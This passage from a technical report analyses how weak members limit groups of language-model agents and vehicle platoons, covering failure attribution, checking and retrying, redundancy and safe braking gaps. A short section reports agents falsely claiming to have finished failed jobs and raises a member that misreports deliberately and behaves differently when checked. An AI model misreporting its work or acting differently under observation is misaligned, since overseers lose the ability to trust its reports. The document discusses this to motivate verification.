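Shapley values can still reveal harm that a leave-one-out test misses. If B and C only guess, removing either one alone leaves accuracy at 0.7, but removing both raises it to 0.9. B and C each have a Shapley value of −0.033. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to train groups of language-model agents and treats a negative value as a sign that an agent lowers the group's performance.

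The plain calculation cannot identify the weakest member of a pipeline, because every incomplete pipeline scores zero. All four agents in the earlier example would receive the same value, a quarter of 0.753. The designer therefore has to replace each missing agent with a standard substitute. Ten members can also form 1,023 groups, each of which needs many runs, so designers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders instead of testing every group.

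### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

After an expensive failure, a designer may have only the record of one run. Finding the responsible agent and step in that record is called failure attribution. The main test of this for language-model groups has been Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs. In each run, experts marked the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

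Asking a language model to read a whole record and name the error works poorly. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that, on the Who&When runs from hand-designed groups, this approach found the right agent 48 per cent of the time and the exact step 5 per cent. Their method first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows errors along these links, looks for agents stuck in loops and selects up to four suspects. A model then judges, without rerunning the job, whether correcting each suspect would have saved the run.

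Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, later collected 220 failures, recording everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. With full records, a tracing agent found the exact step at fault in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent from outputs alone. Rerunning parts of the job raised this to 33 per cent. These figures assume that the tracer knows the correct answer to the task; without it, the best figure was 28 per cent.

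*Who&When Pro* (2026) uses failures with a known cause, so it does not rely on experts' judgement. Its builders replayed the start of a successful run exactly, injected one error and let the run continue. They kept only the cases in which the run then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This produced 12,326 failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on the 6,257 text-only runs to identify the faulty step from its wording.

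| Test | Failures | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-designed groups | 58 natural | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled groups | 126 natural | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Full records | 220 natural | Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | 6,257 injected | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 88.5% |

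The high figures in the last row do not carry over to ordinary failures. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same kind of model on Chen and colleagues' failures, it found the exact step only 27 per cent of the time. It had far fewer training examples there, but injected errors may also be easier to recognise. With the content words masked, the model still found 87 per cent of the injected errors, which suggests that many can be recognised by their form. On injected errors from agent software it had not seen in training, it was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than always choosing the last step.

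### Blaming the wrong member

A tracer that is usually right can still misidentify the weakest member. Suppose a pipeline of three agents fails on 100 jobs, and the first agent caused 50 of the failures, the second 20 and the third 30. The tracer correctly attributes all of the third agent's failures, but only 60 per cent of those caused by each of the other two. It attributes the rest to the third agent, because the wrong result appears there. The tracer is right 72 per cent of the time, about as good as the best results on natural failures, yet it attributes 58 failures to the third agent and only 30 to the first. Collecting more failures would not correct this, because every error adds to the third agent's count.

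Real tracers have biases of this kind. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested models that judged whether a programming job failed because of the agent or because the task was defective. Weaker judges blamed the task too often and came up with plausible defences of the agent.

Experts disagree about blame too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, only 16 per cent were marked by all three, and 56 per cent were marked by just one. One specialist might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another accepts that it starts by writing code.

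Some disagreement comes from using different rules for assigning blame. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent fails to notice. Under the Who&When rule, the research agent is responsible, because the job would have succeeded if its step had been corrected. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the job could still have succeeded until it missed the error. Improving either agent might prevent the next failure, so the designer should also compare how much effort each repair would take.

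Rerunning a failed job gives better evidence of what caused the failure than reading its record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished record cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the run to an intermediate point, change only the suspected cause and let it continue.

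*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested corrections to 62 failed runs by single agents in a simulated back office. Thirteen models each read the record of a failure and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued from that point five times with the replacement and, as a control, five times with its own original action. The control matters because 28 per cent of runs succeeded when the agent simply tried again from a random step. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the control and the worst model's by 32, but no difference between models was statistically reliable. A successful correction doesn't prove that the replaced step originally caused the failure, since a later action can sometimes repair earlier damage.

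A rerun is a fair comparison only if it starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. All the copies of each state matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The final scores never changed, so checking only those would have missed the problem.

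It therefore makes sense to trace many failures and draw up a short list of agents that may be the weakest, allowing for how much work each one did. The designer can then replace these agents one at a time and see whether the group improves on new tasks.

### Ability that changes with conditions

The weakest member can also change from one day to the next. A vehicle's greatest deceleration is roughly

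a = min(F/m, μg),

where F is the force its brakes can apply, m is its mass, μ is the grip between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The 20-tonne truck from the start of this report can slow by 5 metres per second every second, which takes a force of 100 kilonewtons. On a dry road with a grip of 0.7, the tyres could support 6.9, so the brakes set the limit. With a lighter load, the truck could reach that 6.9. In rain, if grip falls to 0.4, the tyres limit it to 3.9 whatever it carries. A car with worn tyres and a grip of 0.3 would then manage only 2.9, making the car the weakest member in the wet.

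An average would be dangerous here. If the loaded truck drives on dry roads nine days out of ten, its average limit is 4.9. A vehicle with that limit stops in 64 metres when braking from 25 metres per second, but the truck needs 80 in the rain. A safe design has to use the lowest limit the truck could have in the conditions it may meet. Measuring the load and road conditions can make this bound less restrictive, as long as the bound also allows for measurement error.

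Tests alone rarely establish a worst case. An agent that completes 100 runs without a failure could still fail in up to 3 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. For cheap tasks that a group repeats many times, the average success rate may be all the designer needs, but it can hide tasks that an agent fails every time. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, by the data company Toloka, describes a benchmark in which tasks that a model consistently failed remained failures 93 to 99 per cent of the time after an upgrade. Designers therefore need separate figures for each kind of task, which is why Bian and colleagues' method predicts the weakest agent separately for each one.

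### Members that misjudge their own ability

Members also make mistakes about how well they can do their parts, so asking them would be simpler but could give wrong answers. A truck may calculate its braking limit from a faulty load sensor, and an agent may report that it has finished a job when it hasn't. Toloka found that models other than OpenAI's GPT models reported "done" on 28 to 45 per cent of the runs they failed.

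Such errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and reports success on 40 per cent of its failures. Another succeeds 85 per cent of the time and reports success on 10 per cent of its failures. If both always report their real successes, the first appears to succeed 88 per cent of the time and the second 86.5 per cent. A group that relied on these reports would mistake the better agent for the weaker one. Checking a sample of finished jobs from each agent would expose the error. It would also help against a member that misreports deliberately, though that member may behave differently when it expects a check.

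In a platoon, a truck that misjudges its own braking in either direction can be dangerous. Overestimating it leads the truck to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, while underestimating it leads the vehicle behind to leave too little room for a sudden stop. Each vehicle therefore needs a cautious lower bound on its braking for setting its own gap and a cautious upper bound to send to the vehicle behind.

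## Comparing the costs of slowing down, excluding and compensating

Whether a designer should slow down for the weakest member, exclude it or compensate for it depends on how much each option would help, what its drawbacks are and how much a failure matters. The four-stage pipeline is an example for comparing them. Its agents succeed 99, 98, 97 and 80 per cent of the time, and the whole job succeeds 75.3 per cent of the time. The first three stages all succeed on 94.1 per cent of jobs, so the pipeline's success rate is always 0.941 times that of the fourth stage.

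### Checking and retrying

Suppose a checker catches 60 per cent of the fourth agent's errors, and the agent then gets one more attempt. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give the failure rate that remains as

e(1 − q) + e × q × eᵣ,

where e is the agent's failure rate, q is the share of errors that the checker catches, and eᵣ is the failure rate of the retry. The first term covers errors that slip past the checker, and the second covers errors that it catches but the retry doesn't fix. An independent retry fails 20 per cent of the time, like any other attempt, so the stage fails with probability

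0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.104.

The stage now succeeds 89.6 per cent of the time, and the pipeline's success rate rises to 0.941 × 0.896 = 0.843.

Real checkers also reject good work, and real retries often repeat the first mistake. To include both, let p be the agent's success rate, f the share of good results that the checker rejects, and ρ the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same job. The first attempt is wrong and the second right on a share p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of jobs, and the reverse happens equally often. If the checker's verdict depends only on whether the work is right, it triggers the helpful change with probability q and the harmful one with probability f. The stage's success rate therefore rises by

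p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)(q − f).

| Case | Fourth stage | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Independent retry, no good work rejected | 0.896 | 0.843 |
| Checker also rejects 20% of good work | 0.864 | 0.813 |
| Attempts have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.848 | 0.798 |
| Both of these problems | 0.832 | 0.783 |
| Retry always repeats the first result | 0.800 | 0.753 |

A checker that rejects good and bad work equally often achieves nothing, even if it catches most errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports one language model that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. Another checker, tested on artificially corrupted answers, accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. With independent retries, the first checker would raise the fourth stage's success rate to 0.880 and the second to 0.894. The second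 would trigger a retry on 51 per cent of jobs, compared with 26 per cent for the first, so the extra computing could offset most of its small advantage.

Assuming that a language model's attempts are independent usually overestimates how much retrying helps. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes an older model that solved 27 per cent of mathematics problems on an average try. Ten independent tries would have solved 96 per cent of them, but the model's measured success rates on each problem implied only 61 per cent, because it almost never solved about a third of them. Retrying may help even less when the agent can still see its failed attempt. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) gives this as the reason a coding agent solved only 81.2 per cent of its tasks within three tries, when independence predicted 98.6 per cent. But agents that started afresh each time fell even further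 short of the prediction, so hard tasks could explain much of the gap.

The checker may have the same blind spots as the agent. Anchan and Sen allow for this by reducing q by the share of errors that have a common cause. If that share is half, the checker effectively catches 30 per cent of errors rather than 60, and the stage reaches only 0.848.

More retries can't make up for a poor checker. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider an agent that retries until the checker accepts its work. In their example, 80 per cent of attempts are right and accepted, while 8 per cent are wrong and accepted. One accepted result in eleven is therefore wrong, and the stage's accuracy cannot exceed 0.909 however often the agent tries. Requiring a second, independent check would raise this limit to 0.962. On one arithmetic task with GPT-6 Astra, Zhao and colleagues found that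 a check cost 0.874 times as much as an attempt. At that ratio, a single check with one retry would roughly double the cost of the stage, and two checks with unlimited retries would more than triple it. The second check may also add less than calculated, because checkers can make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on a mathematics test fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

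### Replacing the weak agent

If a stronger agent with a success rate of 0.97 takes over the fourth stage, the pipeline's success rate rises to 0.941 × 0.97 = 0.913. A checker with a single independent retry could not match this, because even a perfect checker would raise the stage's success rate only to 0.96. However, the stronger agent costs more on every job, including the four out of five that the old agent would have got right.

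Removing the weakest member improves the group's performance only to the level the next-weakest allows. Suppose four robots carry a load together and have top speeds of 0.5, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second. Without the slowest, the group can move at 0.6, a gain of 0.1. To reach 1.0, the group would have to leave out two robots, and the remaining two might not be able to lift the load. Similarly, a platoon that removes the vehicle with the weakest brakes is still limited by the next-weakest brakes.

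The pipeline follows the product rule, so the effect is less abrupt. Raising the fourth stage from 0.80 to 0.97 makes it equal to the third and adds 16 percentage points to the pipeline's result. Raising it further to 1.00 would add only 2.8 points more, and the third stage would then be the weakest.

### Accepting fewer jobs

Throttling a pipeline can mean accepting only jobs that its weak agent handles well, even though the stronger agents could do more. Suppose the group can recognise 60 per cent of jobs on which the fourth agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time. For each job offered, it then produces

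0.6 × 0.95 × 0.941 = 0.536 successes

and 0.6 − 0.536 = 0.064 failures. It refuses the rest.

| Response, per 100 jobs offered | Successes | Failures | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pipeline as it is | 75.3 | 24.7 | 0 |
| Check and retry once | 84.3 | 15.7 | 0 |
| Replace the weak agent | 91.3 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Accept only the easier 60% | 53.6 | 6.4 | 40 |

Let V be the value of a success and L the loss from a failure. Without any response, the average value of a job is 0.753V − 0.247L. With throttling it is 0.536V − 0.064L, which is higher when L is more than about 1.18 times V.

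The refused jobs explain this figure. The fourth agent succeeds on 80 per cent of all jobs and 95 per cent of the accepted ones, so it must succeed on 57.5 per cent of the rest. The whole pipeline would get 54.1 per cent of those right, which makes the odds of success 0.541 to 0.459, or 1.18 to 1. In general, a group should refuse a job if its chance of success is below

L / (V + L).

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, which weighed losses from errors against losses from refusals. If each refusal also costs A, perhaps because the customer goes elsewhere, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(V + L). In the example, throttling is then worthwhile only if L exceeds 1.18V + 2.18A.

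To refuse difficult jobs, the group has to recognise them in advance. If it refused 40 per cent of jobs at random, the jobs it accepted would still fail 24.7 per cent of the time. The break-even ratio is also uncertain when the designer has seen few difficult jobs. If the weak agent succeeds on 23 out of 40, its true success rate on such jobs could plausibly be between 42 and 72 per cent, and the break-even ratio could be between 0.65 and 2.1.

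Refusing a job costs less before the first three agents have worked on it. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) tested a similar idea on chains in which a cheap model passes difficult questions to a more expensive one. Letting the earlier models refuse questions outright raised the refusal rate by 4.1 per cent on average, but cut costs by 13.0 per cent and the error rate by 5.0 per cent.

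### Break-even conditions

Checking and replacement both turn some failures into successes, and each job rescued in this way avoids a loss L and earns V. If a response raises the pipeline's success rate by Δ and costs c more per job, it pays for itself when

Δ(V + L) > c.

Δ is 0.090 for the checker and 0.160 for the replacement. Replacement is better than checking when 0.070(V + L) exceeds the difference in their prices.

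Suppose a success is worth $10, checking and retrying cost an extra $0.20 per job, and the stronger agent costs an extra $1. The table gives the average value per job offered. It excludes the pipeline's ordinary running costs, which throttling would also reduce.

| Response | Failure costs $1 | Failure costs $10 | Failure costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pipeline as it is | $7.28 | $5.06 | −$4.83 |
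| Check and retry once | $8.08 | $6.66 | $0.39 |
| Replace the weak agent | $8.04 | $7.26 | $3.77 |
| Accept only the easier 60% | $5.30 | $4.73 | $2.19 |

Checking is slightly better than replacement when failures are cheap, and replacement is best in the other two columns. If no replacement were available, throttling would be the best option when a failure costs $50.

Leaving aside the price of each option, throttling beats checking when a failure costs more than 3.3 times what a success is worth, and beats replacement when a failure costs more than 16 times that value. But above 8.4 times, even the throttled pipeline loses money on average, so the group would do better to refuse every job. Throttling is therefore worth choosing over replacement only if the replacement is expensive. If a failure costs $50, the replacement would have to add more than $2.59 to the cost of each job.

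The comparison should also include the cost of delay. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compared ordinary models with slower reasoning models on difficult mathematics questions. If waiting was free, the slower models were worth using once a mistake cost more than one cent. If a minute of waiting cost $10, they were worth using only when a mistake cost more than $10. Newer models will have different thresholds, but the same method applies.

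Combining responses can work better than using one alone. For example, the stronger, more expensive agent could take only the difficult 40 per cent of jobs and leave the rest to the weak agent. If the stronger agent succeeds on 94 per cent of the difficult jobs, the pipeline's success rate reaches 0.890, and only those jobs cost the extra dollar. If a failure costs $10, this arrangement is worth $7.41 per job, slightly more than full replacement. If a failure costs $50, it is worth $3.02 per job, less than full replacement.

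A group can also use its checker to stop jobs instead of retrying them. If the checker catches 60 per cent of the fourth agent's errors and the group abandons those jobs, successes stay at 75.3 per 100 and failures fall to 12.7. Retrying those jobs gives 84.3 successes but 15.7 failures, because nobody checks the second attempt. Stopping is the better choice if a failure does more than about three times as much harm as a success does good.

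### Where to put spare members

Engineers face a similar decision when they add spare parts to a machine, which they call the redundancy allocation problem. Coit and Zio (2018), in *The Evolution of System Reliability Optimization*, describe the usual version. A designer chooses which components to use at each stage and how many, aiming for the highest reliability within limits on cost, weight or other properties. Several cheap, less reliable components may take the place of one good one. If stage i has xᵢ copies of a component that works with probability pᵢ, one working copy is enough and failures are independent, the system works with probability

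R = [1 − (1 − p₁)^x₁] × [1 − (1 − p₂)^x₂] × … × [1 − (1 − pₙ)^xₙ].

Adding one identical spare to a stage that has none multiplies R by 2 − pᵢ. For the four stages of the pipeline, the factors are 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.20, so the first spare is best placed at the fourth stage, where it raises R from 0.753 to 0.903. The second spare also does slightly more good there, with a factor of 1.033 against 1.03 at the third stage. The third spare is best placed at the third stage. If all spares cost the same, adding each one where it helps most gives the best arrangement. If prices differ and there are several limits, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

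*Stochastic Inequalities for a Redundancy Enhancement to a Series or Parallel System* (Boland, 1993) proves a general version of this result for components with independent lifetimes. A matching spare that runs alongside the original helps most at the weakest component if every component has to work, and at the strongest if one working component is enough. The rule for the weakest component does not always hold when the spare starts only after the original has stopped.

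Spares for individual stages generally help more than a second copy of the whole system. *Active Redundancy Allocation Strategy at Component and System Level* (Modok, Chowdhury and Kundu, 2026) builds on this principle. With eight agents, duplicating every stage of the pipeline gives a success rate of 0.959, while running two complete pipelines gives 0.939. Both figures assume that something always identifies the good result. If only the finished product can be tested reliably, as may be the case for a program, the designer may have to settle for two complete pipelines.

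Spares can also fail together, which engineers measure with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures caused by events that disable all its copies at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed equipment. At 10 per cent, a pair of agents at the fourth stage would fail on about 5 per cent of jobs, compared with 4 per cent if they failed independently.

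Copies of a language model can fail together far more often than independent agents would. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models work out what a teammate is thinking. Three copies of the same Claude model were all wrong between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Three independent agents that each succeed on 80 per cent of jobs would all fail on 0.8 per cent. If the same multiples applied to them, they would all fail on between 4 and 15 per cent. At the upper end, adding two spares to a single agent would reduce failures only from 20 to 15 per cent of jobs.

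Checkers, like spares, do most good at the weakest stage. The checker that accepts 33.6 per cent of wrong work and rejects 16.2 per cent of correct work would add 8 points to the fourth stage's success rate but only 1 point to the second's. About half of its objections at the fourth stage would be correct, compared with one in 13 at the second, where there are few errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports the same difficulty with tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. When 2 per cent of references were false, only one in every 6 to 10 references flagged by even the best tools was false.

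### What favours each response

The risk of serious failure is a reason to throttle the group if no affordable replacement exists and the group can recognise difficult jobs early. For instance, a company that automates tax returns might accept simple ones and leave the rest to accountants. Throttling would be a poor choice for an ambulance dispatcher, who can't refuse difficult calls.

Replacing the weak agent is attractive when a better one is available and the work is hard to check, as with a translation into a language no other member can read. Replacement doesn't depend on the agents' errors being independent, but the designer should test the new agent at the stage it will take over.

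Checking and retrying suit work that is easier to check than to do, such as code with good tests, as long as the check comes before any harm. A retry can't undo a payment an agent has already sent. The agent's errors also have to vary from one attempt to the next, which the designer can test by running the agent twice on the same 100 jobs. If it fails 20 of them the first time, independent retries should fix about 16. If they fix only 8, the correlation between errors on the two attempts is about 0.5, and checking and retrying will give half the expected gain.

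## Setting gaps and braking limits in a mixed vehicle platoon

A vehicle in a platoon cannot retry an emergency stop, so it needs enough room before the emergency begins. How much room depends on its own brakes, the brakes of the vehicle ahead and its reaction delay. If a truck follows a car with much stronger brakes, the truck can stay far back, the car can limit its braking to an agreed maximum, or the two can change places.

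### The safe gap between two vehicles

A vehicle that brakes at a constant deceleration a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a). Suppose the vehicle ahead travels at v₁ and suddenly brakes at a₁, its maximum. The follower travels at v₂ and starts braking at a₂ after a delay of t seconds. It covers v₂t before its brakes act and v₂²/(2a₂) afterwards, so the gap has to be at least

d = v₂t + v₂²/(2a₂) − v₁²/(2a₁).

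Take the car and truck from the start of this report, which can brake at 10 and 5 metres per second squared (m/s²). If both travel at 25 metres per second and the delay is 0.1 seconds, the truck needs a gap of

2.5 + 62.5 − 31.25 = 33.75 metres.

Only 2.5 metres of this gap comes from the delay, so faster radio messages would barely help. Lowering the speed helps much more, because stopping distances increase with the square of speed. At 12.5 metres per second, the truck needs a gap of just over 9 metres.

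Vehicles with equal brakes need a gap only because of the delay. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* calculates that a gap of 2 metres at 25 metres per second would require a total delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Brakes alone can take up to 100 milliseconds to reach the pressure the controller commands.

The formula holds when the follower is at least as fast as the vehicle ahead and brakes no harder, because the two are then closest after both have stopped. If the car follows the truck, the formula gives a meaningless −28.75 metres. The vehicles are then closest while both are still moving, and at equal speeds the car needs

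a₁a₂t²/(2(a₂ − a₁)),

which is 5 centimetres. In practice, the margin for measurement errors would determine that gap.

The formula also assumes a level road. On a downhill slope of 0.06 radians, or about 6 per cent, gravity reduces both vehicles' deceleration by almost 0.6 m/s², and the truck needs 40 metres. The formula further assumes that the vehicle ahead cannot stop faster than its brakes allow, so the calculated gap may be too short if that vehicle hits something.

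### Braking more gently to drive closer together

If the car's braking is limited to 5 m/s², the two stopping distances cancel out. The truck can then follow at 2.5 metres plus a margin for error, but the car needs twice the distance to stop. Limits between 5 and 10 m/s² give intermediate gaps and stopping distances.

| Car's braking limit | Car's stopping distance | Gap the truck needs | Total |
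|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s² | 31.25 m | 33.75 m | 65 m |
| 8 m/s² | 39.1 m | 25.9 m | 65 m |
| 6 m/s² | 52.1 m | 12.9 m | 65 m |
| 5 m/s² | 62.5 m | 2.5 m | 65 m |

The total stays the same because the truck needs 65 metres to react and stop whatever the car does. A gentler braking limit only moves some of that distance from behind the car to in front of it.

This trade-off is good if the road ahead is clear and the car can see far enough, but bad if an obstacle suddenly appears. With full braking, the car could stop within 50 metres, but at the common limit it would reach an obstacle at that distance still travelling at 11 metres per second. If it braked fully despite the agreed limit, the truck would run into it.

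A long platoon benefits more from this trade-off because only the leader needs extra clear road in front, while the platoon saves space wherever a vehicle with weak brakes follows one with strong brakes.

### Changing a braking limit safely

The common limit has to change when vehicles join or leave, and the change can itself cause a collision. If the car went back to full braking while the truck was still 2.5 metres behind, the truck could no longer stop in time. Mair and Althoff designed their protocol to prevent this. It runs alongside any ordinary platoon controller and works as follows:

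1. Two neighbouring vehicles confirm that they both use the protocol, and the one in front sends its braking limit to the one behind. Without this message, the follower has to assume that the vehicle ahead could brake at 12 m/s², which would increase the truck's gap from 33.75 to 39 metres.
2. Every tenth of a second, the ordinary controller proposes an acceleration. The vehicle's computer simulates applying it for a tenth of a second and then braking fully to a standstill. In the same simulation, the vehicle ahead brakes fully from the start. The computer uses the least favourable value of every uncertain measurement.
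3. If the simulated vehicle never touches the one ahead and stops within the range of its sensors, the real vehicle applies the proposed acceleration.
4. If the proposal fails this test, a fallback controller searches for the highest acceleration that passes.
5. If none passes, perhaps because another car has just cut in, the vehicle brakes fully and warns those behind.

This procedure is called online verification because the computer checks each action just before the vehicle takes it. Each successful check also confirms that if the next proposal fails, the vehicle can brake fully and still stop in time. The vehicle seldom needs to brake that hard. When a platoon of two trucks slowly approached another vehicle in simulation, the fallback controller usually braked at less than 1 m/s².

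A vehicle that adopts a weaker braking limit endangers only itself, since it will take longer to stop behind the vehicle ahead. It therefore repeats its own safety check with the new limit and drops back if necessary before adopting the limit.

Raising a vehicle's braking limit can endanger the vehicle behind it, so the vehicle first sends the proposed limit to its follower. The follower repeats its safety check with that value, drops back if it is too close, and then sends a confirmation. The vehicle ahead adopts the higher limit only after it receives the confirmation. If the confirmation is lost, the vehicle ahead keeps its old limit for longer, which is inconvenient but safe.

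Mair and Althoff prove that changing a limit in this way never makes a safe gap unsafe, either in front of the vehicle or behind it. The proof covers messages that arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all. It works because a follower always assumes that the vehicle ahead may brake at least as hard as that vehicle's current limit allows.

The guarantee holds only if measurement errors stay within known bounds and every vehicle keeps to its reported braking limit. It would not protect a truck from a car that reported a limit of 5 and then braked at 10. It also cannot rule out a collision when a vehicle from outside the platoon cuts in too close. In that case, the protocol assumes that the newcomer will brake only gently for the next few seconds while the follower restores the gap.

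### Removing or reordering vehicles

Mair and Althoff tested the protocol on the simulated platoon of three trucks and two cars described earlier, whose braking limits were 5, 6, 10, 5.5 and 9 m/s². The vehicles settled on a common limit after about 5 seconds and reduced the gaps between them. Some time after the weakest truck had left, the leader braked as hard as the new limit allowed, and no vehicles collided.

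When the truck with the weakest brakes left the platoon, the lowest braking limit rose only from 5 to 5.5 m/s², because another truck's brakes were almost as weak. At 25 metres per second, this shortens the leader's stopping distance from 62.5 to 56.8 metres. Removing the second truck as well would shorten it to 52.1 metres. The leader could stop in 34.7 metres only if all three trucks left.

The next table gives the safe gaps for these vehicles at 25 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and no margin for error. The mixed order is 9, 5.5, 10, 6 and 5 from front to back.

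| Arrangement | All gaps added together | Leader's stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed order, each with its own limit | 60.9 m | 34.7 m |
| Strongest brakes in front | 41.3 m | 31.3 m |
| Weakest brakes in front | 1.1 m | 62.5 m |
| Any order, common limit of 5 | 10.0 m | 62.5 m |
| Weakest truck gone, common limit of 5.5 | 7.5 m | 56.8 m |

Sorting the vehicles in this platoon from strongest brakes at the front to weakest at the back improves on the mixed order in both columns. The mixed order loses space at the two places where a truck follows a car, while the sorted order goes from strong to weak brakes only once.

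Putting the vehicle with the weakest brakes in front allows the shortest gaps, but it also means the leader is the vehicle least able to stop. A common braking limit has much the same drawback, since the leader takes just as long to stop however strong its own brakes are. Unlike a truck with weak brakes, though, a car leading under a common limit could still brake harder to avoid hitting a pedestrian, at the risk of a collision behind it.

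Sorting also has practical drawbacks. A joining vehicle has to reach its proper place in the line, possibly by overtaking, and the right order can change with the load or the weather. A common limit avoids these manoeuvres, so it suits platoons whose membership changes.

### Agreeing on a limit without a coordinator

Vehicles that meet on the road may not know in advance which of them is weakest. *Resilience in Platoons of Cooperative Heterogeneous Vehicles* (Liu, Mair and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find out using only messages between neighbours. Each vehicle starts with its own acceleration and braking limits as its estimate of the platoon's limits. It exchanges estimates with the vehicles directly ahead and behind, and shifts its own towards any weaker value. After a short time, every vehicle's estimate matches the limits of the platoon's weakest member.

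Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a leader and five followers. The vehicles' limits ranged from 0.325 to 0.45 m/s², far below those for emergency braking, so the test covered ordinary changes of speed. When the leader accelerated and braked at up to 0.425 m/s², without a common limit, several followers fell behind as it sped up and two vehicles collided as it slowed down. The platoon stayed together under a common limit of 0.325 m/s², but the leader needed 31 per cent longer to reach any given speed.

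These estimates can only become weaker, so when Mair and Althoff used the scheme in their own simulation, they had to add a reset for when a vehicle leaves. The scheme also cannot distinguish a weak vehicle from one with a faulty report, so a single vehicle that reports 1 m/s² by mistake would hold the whole platoon to that limit.

### Preventing speed changes from growing

Swings in speed can grow along a badly tuned platoon even if all its vehicles have identical brakes. A platoon is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from vehicle to vehicle. According to *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger, 2026), experiments have shown that disturbances do grow in practice with commercial adaptive cruise control, which uses onboard sensors and no radio.

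Differences between vehicles make string stability harder to achieve. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the vehicles therefore also agree on how quickly to respond, using the average of their engine delays and controller settings instead of the weakest value. Once they all respond alike, each follower multiplies the size of a regular speed swing by

1/√(1 + (2πh/T)²),

where h is the time gap in seconds and T is the length of one swing. This factor is always below 1, so the swings shrink. With a time gap of 0.7 seconds and swings that last 10 seconds, it is 0.92. If the leader's speed varies by 10 kilometres per hour, the fifth follower's varies by only 6.4.

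A shorter time gap brings the factor closer to 1, so the platoon dampens disturbances less. Keeping a constant distance at all speeds is harder still. It typically requires messages from the leader as well as from the vehicle directly ahead (Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues, 2026, *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*).

When vehicles respond alike, each can also cope better with a radio failure. It knows how the vehicle ahead responds, so it can estimate the missing message from that vehicle's measured speed. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, losing the messages caused spacing errors of about 5 metres, and using the estimates almost eliminated the errors.

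A string-stable platoon can still crash, because it may dampen small disturbances yet have too little room for a hard stop. Liu and colleagues tested emergency braking with a time gap of 0.3 seconds. The vehicles crashed when they used the ordinary controller alone, but not when they also checked each action in advance, much as in Mair and Althoff's protocol.

### Climbing hills

On a hill, the weakest member is usually the truck with the least engine power for its weight, even if its brakes are excellent. To hold a speed v on a slope with angle α, a truck needs engine power of

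P = v(mg sin α + cmg + kv²),

where m is its mass, g is gravity, c is the rolling resistance of its tyres and k describes its air drag. For their calculations, Turri, Besselink and Johansson (2015), in *Cooperative look-ahead control for fuel-efficient and safe heavy-duty vehicle platooning*, use a truck with 298 kilowatts and vary its mass from 35 to 45 tonnes. On a long climb of 4 per cent, and with a typical drag coefficient of 0.6, such a truck can hold the following speeds:

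| Mass | Highest steady speed |
|---|---|
| 35 tonnes | 18.6 m/s |
| 40 tonnes | 16.7 m/s |
| 45 tonnes | 15.1 m/s |

If the lightest truck led at its best speed, the heaviest would fall 210 metres behind in a minute, so the platoon has to split up or climb at 15.1 metres per second.

Turri and colleagues chose to keep the platoon together. For each point on the road, a central program uses a map of the hills to plan one speed that every truck can reach given its mass and engine. It chooses the speeds that save the most fuel for the whole platoon without making the journey too slow.

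Each truck changes speed when it reaches the same place, rather than at the same time as the others. Keeping a constant distance between trucks would waste energy. When the first truck slowed at the foot of a hill, the second would have to brake while still on level ground and would start the climb with less speed.

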